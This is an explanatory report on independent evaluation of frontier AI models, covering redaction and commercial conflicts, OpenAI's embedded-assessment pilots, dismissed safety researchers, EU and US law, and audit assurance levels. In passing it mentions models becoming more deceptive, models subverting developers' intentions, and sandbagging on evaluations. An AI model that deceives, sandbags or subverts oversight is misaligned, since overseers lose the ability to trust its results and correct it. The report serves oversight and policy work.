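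A company needs a chance to check a report before publication, because an evaluator might unknowingly reveal a trade secret or an unpatched security flaw. But information about a model's risks is often a trade secret too. Suppose a company trained a model with a new kind of reward that made it more capable and also more deceptive. A useful report would have to describe the reward, and the company would want to remove that description.

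More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so. An evaluator who embarrasses a company might not get access again.

There is some evidence of this pressure. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have reported on incomplete evidence.

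METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. They said OpenAI had redacted non-public information, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. That influence didn't come from a contract, so a contract that guarantees editorial independence wouldn't entirely remove it.

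Extra days on site would not have been enough on their own. The investigators had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who found the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Commercial ties

Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator in September, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. The evaluators' open letter says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

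If Accenture earns much more from selling services based on Claude than from evaluating it, an unfavorable report could cost it more than the evaluation pays. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, because an evaluator whose reports nobody trusts is of no use. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting.

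Somebody has to pay for evaluations, and large firms can supply more staff than a nonprofit can. Companies that publish accounts pay their own auditors, and the usual way to limit this conflict of interest is to restrict what else the auditor can sell them. Evaluators could adopt the same rule without waiting for new funding.

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do the work.

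### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job. The table summarises the terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training snapshots, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
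| Goodfire | Training runs, to help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its own interpretability tools, on model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Selected models, their raw chains of thought, tests, transcripts and safety documents |

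Goodfire's terms are the only ones that explicitly include analysing model internals. Fine-tuning does not appear in any of the terms, though METR can run "elicitation experiments", which might include it. Apollo Research and Transluce will get the tools and computing power for independent tests.

Goodfire's work with OpenAI is a significant step forward because outsiders will use interpretability tools on a leading company's closed models. Goodfire, the assessor with the clearest access to model internals, will publish findings as the work goes on, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

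Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that was due to start in early December. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access.

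Some of the other terms are good. Transluce has editorial control, except for redactions and that ban. It accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It will also send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see all the evidence. A longer assessment with broader access should follow in early 2027.

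Apollo Research has more time, as its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo Research can report it. If it can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company some control over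 true claims that are hard to prove.

Critics say this falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

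The critics are right about the promise, because employees aren't normally limited to speaking with colleagues on a list or unable to read anyone's messages. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. But the projects address useful questions, and METR and Apollo Research may learn things from training snapshots that they couldn't learn from a finished model.

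### The dismissed researchers

The argument about access to employees became more heated because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

The three say that the new programme makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants and retreats from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

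OpenAI has a legitimate interest in deciding who can share its secrets, because it couldn't promise customers or investors confidentiality if each employee decided alone what to tell outsiders. A list of approved contacts at least makes clear who may speak. The public evidence doesn't establish what the researchers shared or what permission they had, so we can't tell from it whether these dismissals were fair.

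Whether or not the dismissals were fair, an employee who knows about a problem, and knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with evaluators, may decide to say nothing. This makes Anthropic's instruction to its staff to share information with METR more valuable, as long as they believe the company means it.

### What EU law requires

A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, so many evaluators want legal backing. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but it doesn't give outside evaluators a right of access.

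The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

Under the Code, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

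The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example of a suitable technique. Evaluations should match the elicitation available to relevant attackers and minimise the risk that the model is sandbagging. The experiments with password-locked models and Cedar strongly suggest that a serious check for sandbagging sometimes needs fine-tuning.

The word "appropriate" is an important qualification in the Code. Suppose an outside evaluator wants to fine-tune a model to check a low biology score, and the developer offers only a helpful-only version. The developer could say that this access is appropriate for the risk, or that it has already done the fine-tuning itself. The evaluator would have good arguments under the Code for being allowed to fine-tune the model, but no power to require it. Charnock and colleagues drew up their access levels partly to define "appropriate"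 more precisely.

The Code also addresses some of the evaluators' worries. When a signatory provides the access the Code requires after a model's release, it shouldn't train on evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without their permission, and it shouldn't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on testing and disclosure. These promises would help an evaluator whose test questions have to pass through the developer's servers, although the evaluator would have trouble checking that the developer kept them.

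Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

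That wording doesn't list fine-tuning or activations, but it seems broad enough to cover both, since it clearly extends beyond an API that serves only prompts. A provider might dispute this in a particular case. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

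Unlike an embedded evaluator, the Commission therefore has a right of access even when the company would prefer to refuse. It must protect trade secrets, but it can read evidence that a company wouldn't let anyone publish. It still needs people who know how to run these tests, and many of them work for the same few organisations that depend on the companies' goodwill.

### What American law requires

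The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, including how much access evaluators should get.

A company can satisfy such an accord in many ways. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, but a much weaker programme with no access to training snapshots or raw chains of thought might also satisfy it.

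California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were. The law doesn't require developers to give those evaluators any particular kind of access, such as fine-tuning or activations, so a developer that offered only a week of prompting could comply by describing it accurately.

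Disclosure can still pressure a company, particularly if its rivals offer more. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a problem may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

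States can also make audits compulsory, and Illinois has an audit law, but legislators still have to decide what auditors may do with the model. If auditors only have to check that a company followed its published safety policy, they could do much of the work with documents and interviews. They would need deeper access to confirm that the company's test results were correct.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and others. A lawsuit like this can force a company to hand over documents that it wouldn't show an evaluator, but it is a slow way to learn about a model and usually starts after something has gone wrong.

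### AVERI's assurance levels

Laws and contracts could be more precise if they referred to a common standard. AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in the double-blind pilot with Gemini, proposed one in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors at AAL-1 examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at AAL-4 continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

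These assurance levels describe how confident other people can be in an auditor's conclusions, while Charnock and colleagues' similarly named AL1 to AL3 describe the access a developer gives an evaluator. An evaluator could have access to every activation in a model and still provide little assurance if the developer had secretly loaded a different model. An auditor could also provide good assurance about a company's security practices without any access to activations.

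METR's November assessment shows why the distinction is useful. METR saw a great deal of confidential information, but it worked for a limited time and relied mostly on data that Anthropic supplied. An assessment like this can catch an honest mistake or an optimistic summary, and METR did say that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. It would be much less reliable if a company had prepared false data. A higher assurance level would require auditors to collect more of the data themselves.

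The assurance levels don't specify which technique an auditor should use, so a regulator would probably need to set access requirements as well. To check a claim that a model isn't sandbagging, the regulator could require fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples and proof that the tested weights were the ones the developer planned to release. To check a claim that a company follows its own safety policy, it could require staff interviews and access to internal messages, which none of OpenAI's four assessors has.
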